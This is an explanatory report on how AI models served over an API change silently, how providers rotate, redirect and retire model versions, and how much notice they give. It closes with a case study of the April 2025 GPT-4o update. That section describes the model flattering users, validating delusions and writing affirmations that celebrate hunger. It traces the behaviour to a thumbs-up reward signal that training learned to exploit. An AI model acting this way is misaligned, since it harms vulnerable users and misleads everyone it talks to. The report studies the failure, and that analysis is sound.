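# Silent Updates and Rapid Version Turnover in AI Models Served Over an API

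## What does a model's name on an API stand for?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. Most of the learning happens in one very large first training run. Later rounds, known as post-training, shape the model's manner and what it refuses to do.

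Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own computers and sell access to the models. The public mostly uses them through apps such as ChatGPT or Claude, while developers use an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to a model on the provider's computers. Each request includes a model name, such as `gpt-6.1-sol` or `claude-opus-5`, and goes to an endpoint, meaning one model served by one provider at one address.

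A model's name on an API doesn't necessarily stand for a fixed product, because a provider can change much of what produces the answers while keeping the same name. If it does this without telling users, it has made a silent change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) identify three groups who rely on this not happening: developers, who don't want an application to get worse overnight; researchers, who want to be able to repeat an experiment; and regulators, who assess a model once and then assume that the API goes on serving the same one. Names also appear and disappear as providers release, replace and withdraw versions. The rate at which this happens, called version turnover, limits how long a developer can keep using any one of them.

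### One request, from the program to the answer

Marlow Mutual, an invented insurer, has a tool that sorts incoming claims. The tool sends the text of each claim, often with a photograph of the damage, to a model over an API, and the model answers "pay", "query" or "investigate". Before launch, Marlow's staff ran the tool on 2,000 old claims and were happy with the result. Each new claim goes through roughly the steps below, though the order differs between providers.

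The provider looks up the model name in each request to determine which version to run. A name can stand for one fixed version or for whichever version is newest. If it stands for the newest, two identical requests sent a month apart can reach different models.

A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. On the API, Marlow writes its own system prompt, which contains its rules for sorting claims. In a consumer app, the provider writes it. Anthropic puts one at the start of every conversation in Claude's apps and revises it from time to time, but according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, these revisions do not apply to the API.

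Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that Fable models also run automated safety checks, called classifiers, on every request, including any files and search results. The classifiers are deliberately broad, so a claim from a drug-design laboratory could trigger the one for biology. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Marlow's tool would then get a normal response and no error message, but with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and possibly no text. The tool expects one of three words, so it also has to handle a response that contains none of them. Marlow can arrange in advance for another Claude model to take over such requests, and the response then names the model that answered.

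A router may send a request to one of many machines or to one of several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the single name covered a group of models. According to The Decoder, the router analysed each query and picked either a fast, cheap model or a slower one with more reasoning ability. Fortune (2025) quoted a start-up founder, Anand Chowdhary, on the uneven results: "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." By late September OpenAI was also testing a rule that could switch models for a single message on a sensitive subject. Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the app would tell users which model was active if they asked.

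The request then reaches the weights, where some engineering choices affect the result. Engineers can store each weight with fewer digits, called quantization, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its behaviour. The chips and the low-level code that do the arithmetic also affect the result, as does the mix of other customers' requests that a machine happens to process in the same batch. This is why the probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything.

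Last comes sampling, which turns probabilities into text. The model's raw output is a score *z* for each possible token, and the usual method converts scores into probabilities using a setting called temperature, *T*:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that for some claim "pay" has a score of 2, "query" has a score of 1, and everything else is negligible. At *T* = 1 the tool answers "pay" 73% of the time. With the same weights, that rises to 88% at *T* = 0.5 and falls to 62% at *T* = 2. The developer chooses the temperature on many models, but GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom value, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, so OpenAI sets it. Many recent models also have a setting for how long to reason before answering, and the provider picks the default.

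The serving stack is everything besides the weights that affects the answer (hardware, inference software, number precision, routers, safety filters). For a fixed version on an API, a new name normally indicates new weights and normally gives no information about the stack. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a model ID stay the same, while the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change over time and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. If a previously stable ID starts behaving oddly, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause. For example, Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 6 August 2026 without renaming the Fable models it guards.

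In ChatGPT, a model can keep its name while its behavior changes. OpenAI twice changed how GPT-5.2 Instant writes within three weeks in early 2026 without renaming it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute the January change to a new system prompt. They describe the February change only as better "response style and quality", which could mean new weights or something else.

### Why one change can reach everyone

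Teams can download some models and run them on their own machines. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI released the weights of two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. A downloaded copy is a file that stays the same, including any flaws, until whoever holds it replaces it.

Customers can use a served model only through a connection to the provider's machines. When the provider replaces the model on those machines, every customer's next request goes to the new version, although providers often spread the switch over days. Customers install nothing, so they cannot decline the update, and they cannot keep the old version because they never had a copy. This also lets the provider fix a fault for everyone at once.

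A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company still reaches it through an API, and can't be sure the company is running the published weights. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial endpoints, nearly all of the changes they suspected were in open-weight models.

Providers change what they serve for ordinary reasons. They want better answers, as when OpenAI trimmed teaser phrases like "You'll never believe…" from GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. They also want to spend less, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some may quietly serve quantized versions, or lighter models at busy hours. They have to respond to new jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals. They also respond to user complaints. Fortune reported that OpenAI quickly brought back the older GPT-4o for some paying customers after the uproar over GPT-5.

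### Snapshots, aliases, redirects and rollbacks

A snapshot is a version of a model that has its own identifier and that the provider says it will not change. Developers who use one say they have "pinned" the version. An alias is a name that points to a snapshot, and the provider can later point it to a different one.

An alias and a snapshot can have similar names. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. The company calls it "a common misconception" that these newer undated names move to the latest version, as the previous generation's did.

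Other aliases are easier to recognise. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to whatever model ChatGPT currently offers. OpenAI moved it to a different model on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, each time recommending other models for production use. Google switches `gemini-flash-latest` with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email.

A redirect keeps a service running by answering requests for one model identifier with a different model. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations with them continued with GPT-5.3 Instant or a version of GPT-5.4.

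A rollback returns a service to an earlier version. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an o4-mini snapshot less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was meant to improve response length, but automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. (OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update that April got much more publicity.) For users, a rollback is another change under the same name, so the model changed twice for anyone who relied on o4-mini that week.

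### The app and the API

Much confusion about whether "the model" has changed comes from mixing up consumer apps with the API. In a consumer app, the provider chooses almost everything, including the system prompt, the routing, the default thinking time and which models appear in the menu. On the API, the developer specifies the model by name and writes the instructions, while the provider still controls the serving stack.

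In spring 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, got worse although the weights of the model behind it had not changed. After users had complained for weeks, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes: a lower default for reasoning effort, a caching bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to be brief. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three by 20 April. It found that its API was unaffected, so a developer calling Claude Opus 4.6 directly with their own prompt would not have had these problems, while a colleague using what looked like the same model in Claude Code would have. However, the changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that developers use to build their own tools.

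OpenAI also withdraws models from ChatGPT and the API on separate schedules. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but is keeping two dated GPT-4o snapshots running on the API until 14 January 2027.

Aliases such as `chat-latest` don't fit neatly into the division between apps and the API. A developer who uses one is on the API, but the model changes at the app's pace. For stability, then, the useful distinction separates apps and moving aliases from pinned snapshots.

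### Three ways a change can reach Marlow Mutual

Suppose first that the name stays the same. One Monday, Marlow's tool starts marking a tenth more claims "investigate". Marlow hasn't touched its code, and the provider has announced nothing. The provider may have added a safety filter or started rounding the weights more coarsely. If the name is an alias, it may now point to a different model. Or nothing may have changed, and the week's claims were just unusual. Marlow can't easily tell which of these happened. Its test on 2,000 old claims may describe a system that no longer exists, and no one has prompted Marlow to run it again. Most documented cases of silent changes involve apps and moving aliases, and there is much less evidence of them in pinned snapshots.

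Providers sometimes announce a change to a model whose name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how both models handled images, and it recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. If Marlow was using `gpt-6-sol`, its tool probably got better at judging photographs of dented cars, but any rule its staff had written to compensate for the bug was now out of date. OpenAI had already made the fix when it gave this notice, whereas two weeks' warning before an alias moves would give Marlow time to test the new version first.

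In the remaining case, the provider openly releases a model under a new name and withdraws the old one. Suppose Marlow had pinned `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that this snapshot would shut down on 11 December. The replacement it now recommends, `gpt-6.1-sol`, came out only on 29 September, more than halfway through the notice period. After the shutdown date the old name stops working (at Google, a request for a retired model typically returns a 404 "not found" error), and claims pile up unless Marlow has switched models. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. For Marlow, that means rerunning the 2,000 old claims with a system prompt its staff wrote for a different model. If 40 of them land in a different queue, someone has to check which model was right on each.

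## What do providers promise, and how fast do versions turn over?

Pinning a snapshot helps Marlow only if the provider leaves the snapshot unchanged and keeps it available long enough to justify the testing. Providers treat these as separate promises. Their written policies are fairly firm about which model a fixed name refers to, but they differ a lot on how long the name will keep working.

### The written rules

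Anthropic gives the clearest guarantee about what stays fixed in a model. It keeps the weights and configuration behind each model ID fixed, though not the serving stack, and releases any updated version under a new ID. Each ID has its own retirement schedule, but these versioning rules set no minimum notice period.

Google divides its model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It recommends stable names for most finished products, but says only that the models behind them "usually don't change". It promises at least two weeks' notice before it withdraws a preview, and doesn't promise that experimental models will stay available. On 20 July 2026 it limited its two-week notice about moving a "latest" alias to cases where the change is breaking, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation. Developers normally call a change "breaking"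 when it makes existing code fail, so a new model that accepts the same requests but sorts Marlow's claims differently might not count.

OpenAI has the most detailed rules on retirement. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, meaning finished releases rather than previews. Image generators and specialised variants, such as versions tuned for chat or coding, get at least three months. OpenAI may withdraw a preview with much less notice, such as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. These rules cover the API but not ChatGPT.

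Besides its dated snapshots and `chat-latest`, OpenAI has offered moving aliases that contain a version number. It moved `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` to a newer model on 10 February 2026 and did the same with `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 16 March.

Providers can also change their promises. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page added image generators to its list of models that get only three months' notice. Customers of `gpt-image-1.5` had received almost exactly six months' notice in June, while customers of its successor, `gpt-image-2`, received three months' notice in November.

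### How long a version lasts

Turnover was especially fast in Google's Flash line of quicker, cheaper models. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, 3.6 on 21 July, 3.7 on 13 August and 3.8 on 2 September. The three successors arrived within 106 days, and the gap between releases shrank from nine weeks to under three. OpenAI added GPT-5.4 to its API on 5 March, GPT-5.5 on 24 April, GPT-5.6 on 9 July and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6 Sol followed on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

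A new release doesn't force anyone to switch, though. Marlow needs to know how long the old name keeps reaching the old model. The table shows the time from each version's release to the day the provider withdrew it or redirected its name. If a name contains a date, that date serves as the start.

| Version | Service | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | May 2024 | 13 Feb 2026 | 21, with a gap in August 2025 |
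| GPT-5 | ChatGPT | 7 Aug 2025 | 13 Feb 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | ChatGPT | Nov 2025 | 11 Mar 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | ChatGPT | 11 Dec 2025 | 12 Jun 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ChatGPT | 9 Jul 2026 | 23 Dec 2026 (planned) | 5.5 |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | OpenAI API | Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (planned) | 16 |
| `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` | OpenAI API | Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2027 (planned) | 16.5 |
| `claude-opus-4-20250514` | Claude API | May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 |
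| `gemini-2.5-pro` | Gemini API | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17.5 |
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | Gemini API | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 3.5 |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | Gemini API | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 4.5 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | Gemini API | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 2 |
| `gemini-4-argon` | Gemini API | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 (planned) | 2 |

The GPT-5 models in the table lasted four to six months in ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 had the shortest run. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) noted that it was a month old when OpenAI announced GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol is due to leave the app's Chat tab on 23 December, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of OpenAI's announcements. The model behind the `chat-latest` alias changes more often. OpenAI introduced the alias on 5 May 2026 and had pointed it to a new model five times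 by 24 November, or about once every six weeks.

Pinned versions on the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs have usually lasted a year or more. PulseAugur (2026), a news aggregator, gives 15 June 2026 as the retirement date for Claude Opus 4. The name of its successor, Opus 4.1, includes the date 5 August 2025, and TrueFoundry, which sells model-management software, listed that model's retirement for 5 August 2026. Some older snapshots lasted much longer, including a GPT-4 snapshot that OpenAI served from June 2023 until October 2026.

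Google's stable models used to last about as long, but several recent ones have not. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept its own name for eight weeks, less time than any ChatGPT model in the table, so a pinned API version doesn't always outlast a consumer one. If Marlow needs three weeks to rerun its 2,000 claims on a new model and check the differences, that takes up three of about 70 weeks for `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but would have taken up three of eight for `gemini-3.7-flash`.

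The table leaves out versions that are still running, such as GPT-5.2 on the API, so it understates the average lifespan of recent models.

### When a name outlives its model

After a provider retires a version, requests for it either fail or go to another model. OpenAI's API and Google Cloud, where large companies often buy Google's models, normally reject these requests. On the Gemini API, its separate service for developers, Google has often redirected them instead.

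Google has redirected even model names that contain dates. On 6 May 2025 it released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and, the same day, redirected the previous one, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, to it. On 26 June it redirected both previews to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`. A developer who chose the March preview when it went on sale in early April would have used three versions in twelve weeks without changing any code.

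In March 2026 Google announced that it had shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but the model name `gemini-3-pro-preview` kept working and pointed to version 3.1. Google later redirected requests for stable models too. On 8 October it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 and requests for 3.7 to 3.8. It had launched 3.7 in August with an introductory price advertised through 31 December, nearly three months after the redirect began.

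The redirect on 1 December was a bigger change, sending requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` to `gemini-3.8-flash`, a newer model from the cheaper line, at that model's prices. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's changelog, lists several breaking changes, including different rules for calling outside functions and the loss of the old setting for how much the model thinks. A program could work as before, behave differently or fail, depending on which features it used.

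The next change comes on 15 December, when Google will redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon accepts the same requests at the same price per token, but it can use more tokens for thinking, so the same task may cost more and take longer. Google advises customers to check their time limits and caps on output length before the switch.

An error would stop Marlow's claims queue, and someone would notice within the hour. A redirect would instead send claims to a model that nobody at Marlow had tested, and if the requests still worked, the tool might not alert the staff. Google announces these redirects, so they aren't silent, but a customer who misses the announcement is in much the same position as one whose model changed silently.

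Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) records that in June OpenAI moved existing GPT-5.2 threads in ChatGPT to the matching GPT-5.5 model, as it had moved GPT-5.1 threads to a newer model in March.

### Notice promised and notice given

OpenAI has mostly kept to its notice periods. It gave customers of the main GPT-5 snapshot and GPT-5.1 exactly six months' notice. Customers of `gpt-5.2-chat-latest`, a specialised variant, had from 8 May to 10 August 2026, just over the promised three months. OpenAI is giving customers of `gpt-5.3-codex` six months, though its rules require only three.

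GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 look like an exception. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining dated snapshots of both, along with their "mini" versions, on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice for models that appear to be generally available. Its retirement table gave no safety or compliance reason. In April OpenAI had given six months' notice for an older GPT-4o snapshot and for GPT-4.1 nano, so it doesn't seem to have given these families a shorter notice period from the start.

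Google broke its two-week rule for previews at least once, judging by its changelog. It announced on 26 February 2026 that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and did so on 9 March, 11 days later. Customers may have heard earlier by email or through Google's forum post *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*. Google gave other previews the full notice period, including 21 days for a September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

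On its models page, Google sets no minimum notice period for stable models, and the notice it gives varies widely. Users of Gemini 2.0 Flash had 103 days, users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 29, and users of Gemini 4 Argon have 14. Google announced the deprecation of Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash on the day it redirected them, with no earlier warning in its changelog. At OpenAI, a "deprecated" model has a shutdown date but still works until then, so developers used to OpenAI's meaning could easily misread Google's.

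Even the date of a change can be hard to establish. Google's changelog entry for 19 May 2026, the release date of Gemini 3.5 Flash, says that `gemini-flash-latest` now points to that model. But Tech Dev Notes logged the addition of that statement on 26 June. The alias may have moved in May or some weeks later, so a developer can't tell from the changelog whether the move could explain a shift in results from early June.

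Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 users 62 days, from 14 April to 15 June 2026, according to PulseAugur.

OpenAI has given between about two weeks and three months' notice before retiring models from ChatGPT. It announced GPT-4o's retirement date 15 days ahead, allowed 30 days for GPT-4.5 and gave o3 a 90-day "sunset period". A model can also leave the API before it leaves ChatGPT. OpenAI scheduled the GPT-4.5 API preview's shutdown for July 2025 but kept the model available to paying ChatGPT users until June 2026.

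### Announced changes under the same name

OpenAI also updates models in place. Since the April 2025 episode with GPT-4o, it has announced quite a few such updates in its release notes, most of them to the "Instant" models, which answer without a long reasoning phase.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise users in distress and respond better to them. It changed GPT-5.2 Instant twice, on 22 January and 10 February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the February update "Not a huge change", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). In March, OpenAI revised the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant 13 days after releasing it.

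Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* reported that GPT-5.5 Instant then replaced GPT-5.3 as the default for all ChatGPT users. On 28 May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API to make its answers easier to read and less reliant on bullet points. The update also removed canvas, a side panel for editing text and code, from the GPT-5.5 models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Instant now better understands what users actually want* describes another update, meant to help GPT-5.5 Instant identify the goal behind a question. The article calls it the most-used model in ChatGPT, so a small change to its style reaches a very large number of people.

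On 16 October OpenAI changed GPT-6 Pro more substantially but kept its name in the menu. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the model became faster and could now run several agents in parallel on parts of a task.

On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally shortened Extended, the setting for people who want more careful reasoning. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February and described all of these changes in a release note that day. If it had not announced them earlier, users who chose Extended got less thinking time for 25 days without being told.

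Most of these updates affected the app, or developers who used a moving alias. OpenAI has also announced a few changes to named API models. On 3 February it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by improving the software that runs it, and said the weights were unchanged. On 13 March, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, it fixed a bug in the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers the model can process. It told customers that some image tasks might improve and that they didn't need to do anything. That advice is a bit too relaxed for Marlow and its photographs of dented cars, because even an improvement can move a claim from one queue to another. OpenAI fixed a similar bug in GPT-6 Sol and Luna that September, but that time it recommended new evaluations.

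### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. Many people liked the model, but when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu and presented GPT-5 as a replacement that combined the best of its earlier models. Fortune reported an uproar, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for some paying customers.

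OpenAI did not reverse its second withdrawal of GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February. That same day in February it also removed GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, which had displaced GPT-4o six months earlier.

Developers could still reach GPT-4o through dated snapshots on the API, but OpenAI also shut down `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the alias for the version used in the app. In November 2025 it had told the alias's users that it would shut down on 17 February 2026, and recommended `gpt-5.1-chat-latest` as the replacement. OpenAI shut down the replacement on 23 July 2026, so developers who switched to it at the February deadline had a little over five months before they had to move again.

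### Why providers retire models, and why users object

When OpenAI retired o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, it said few people used them and it wanted to serve its newest models better. For a group of API snapshots in April 2026, it cited reliability and making it easier for developers to choose the right model. Google has given capacity as a reason for restricting older models. These explanations are plausible because a provider has to keep chips ready with a model's weights loaded to answer promptly, and chips reserved for a little-used model can't handle extra demand for a popular one. Every extra version also needs its own maintenance and safety monitoring.

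Low overall usage is a poor measure of how much a model matters to the people who still use it. In reply to Google's notice about Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one developer regretted the loss of a different model, the September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. It was the only model they had found that did a specific task in their app consistently and without making things up. A newer model with better average scores may be worse at that task, and the developer has to find a replacement and pay to test it.

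Providers have options between full service and shutdown. OpenAI sometimes lets developers reserve dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, though this probably helps a large bank more than it helps Marlow. The arrangement suggests that cost is a large part of the problem, since OpenAI will keep at least some old models running for customers who pay for the machines.

Google tried another compromise with Gemini 2.5, but it didn't last long. In the first half of 2026, a developer on Google's forum asked what they were supposed to move to, since they understood that both models would be shut down on 17 June and the newer Gemini 3 models were still previews. Google released a stable successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 19 May, 29 days before the shutdown was due, then let that deadline pass without shutting the older models down. TrueFoundry later listed 16 October as the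 earliest shutdown date, and at the start of August Google removed the shutdown dates from its documentation.

On 18 September Google closed the 2.5 models to new users to keep enough capacity for existing users. It said the models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. That notice came on 2 November, for both Pro and Flash. A developer who had taken the September statement as permission to delay migrating had 74 days from then until Google sent their requests to a different model.

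## What happened when GPT-4o was updated in April 2025?

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. Most such updates attract little attention, but this version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then explained in some detail how it had trained, tested and approved the update, so outsiders can trace the fault much further back than usual.

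Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model pursues human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate its answers instead of improving the answers. ChatGPT users do some of this rating when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply.

### Six days in April

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and OpenAI had updated it several times under the same name, most recently on 27 March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the next update began rolling out on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "improved both intelligence and personality".

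Complaints came quickly. By Saturday, Altman had admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery, and had promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In a later post, which Willison reproduced, he blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" and promised some fixes that day and others that week. OpenAI's staff monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted.

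Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, which is only text and so could be changed quickly. Willison (2025) suspected that the company had removed the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", though OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. But the update had also replaced the weights, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued at the time that instructions alone can't easily undo flattery that a model has learned in training.

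On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. Fortune reported that on Tuesday afternoon Altman said the update was "100% rolled back for free users" and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. A paying customer's ChatGPT could therefore have changed three times in six days, with new weights on Thursday, a new system prompt on Sunday and the old weights again on Tuesday, all under the name GPT-4o.

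The rollback removed the worst version of GPT-4o, but the version it restored as the default was also somewhat sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI withdrew the version called HH and went back to the March version, which employees called GG. Altman's complaint about "the last couple" of updates covered GG as well, but OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

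### What users saw, and how many saw it

When a Reddit user asked about selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift, the model called the idea genius and, according to VentureBeat (2025), suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model responded that it "has potential". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of a user for coming off their medication. In another conversation, it seemed to reassure a user who said they had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats.

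Some replies were worse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. VentureBeat describes a user who pretended to have paranoid delusions, and ChatGPT praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

People chose which screenshots to share, and several of the worst came from users who were deliberately testing the model. The screenshots therefore show what this version could do, but not how often it did it. OpenAI's description supports the more serious examples, though. The company wrote that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which goes well beyond compliments.

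OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's total weekly users at the time as 500 million. OpenAI did not say in either of its two explanations how many people got the update. GPT-4o was the default and the rollout was complete by Friday, so most people who opened ChatGPT that weekend probably used the new version. The update plausibly reached hundreds of millions of people, with 500 million as a rough ceiling because some users picked a different model or didn't open the app.

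It is much harder to say how many people the April update harmed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died. The reporters don't attribute these cases to the April update in particular, and it was in use for less than a week. Altman and other executives had started getting strange emails in March, before the update, from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

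### How a thumbs-up can reward flattery

OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model and trains it to imitate good responses, some written by humans and some by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Which signals OpenAI uses and how it weights them shape the resulting model.

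In the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful business. One candidate reply is frank about the risks and the other is flattering. The primary signal *P* gives the frank reply 0.80 and the flattering one 0.60. A second signal *T*, which predicts how likely the user is to click thumbs-up, gives the frank reply 0.40 and the flattering one 0.90.

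At first only *P* counts. Then the company considers two changes. The first brings in the thumbs signal with a weight of a quarter:

$$R = 0.75\,P + 0.25\,T$$

The second improves the model's memory. The flattering reply can now mention the user's past successes, which raises its helpfulness score on the primary signal slightly, to 0.65.

| Changes in place | Frank reply | Flattering reply | Higher score |
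|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.800 | 0.600 | Frank |
| Memory only | 0.800 | 0.650 | Frank |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.700 | 0.675 | Frank |
| Both | 0.700 | 0.713 | Flattering |

The frank reply wins when each change is tested separately, but adding the thumbs signal with memory already in place makes it lose. Although the final gap is tiny, training repeats comparisons like this over many prompts and makes the winning kind of reply slightly more likely each time.

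Lambert, who writes about how companies train models, thinks OpenAI probably trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that this predictor was too easy to exploit. He says reinforcement learning with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. A thumbs-up may mean only that the user enjoyed the reply, while a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Lambert quotes John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as users do when they click these buttons.

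OpenAI called its account an "early assessment" and didn't publish the weights of the signals or a test with one change removed at a time, so how much each change contributed remains unclear. There is good evidence that the thumbs signal contributed, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources also blamed it. OpenAI also reported that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that this happens broadly.

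### Why the checks missed it

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions put to the model without involving users. The tests covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but OpenAI later concluded that the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

The safety tests that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime, and not on harm to users such as a person who wants encouragement to stop taking their medication. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. It had tests for hallucination and deception too, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the candidates with the highest scores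 for intelligence and safety went on to user testing, so HH had evidently done well on the safety tests.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two replies people prefer, and how much they use the app. People seemed to like HH, and four employees told the Times reporters that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. But this test could hardly have exposed the fault, since effective flattery would improve the results, and a model trained partly to win thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them.

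OpenAI's least formal check came closest to catching the update's sycophancy. In-house experts talk to each new model at length before launch, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI wrote that the testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, because some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

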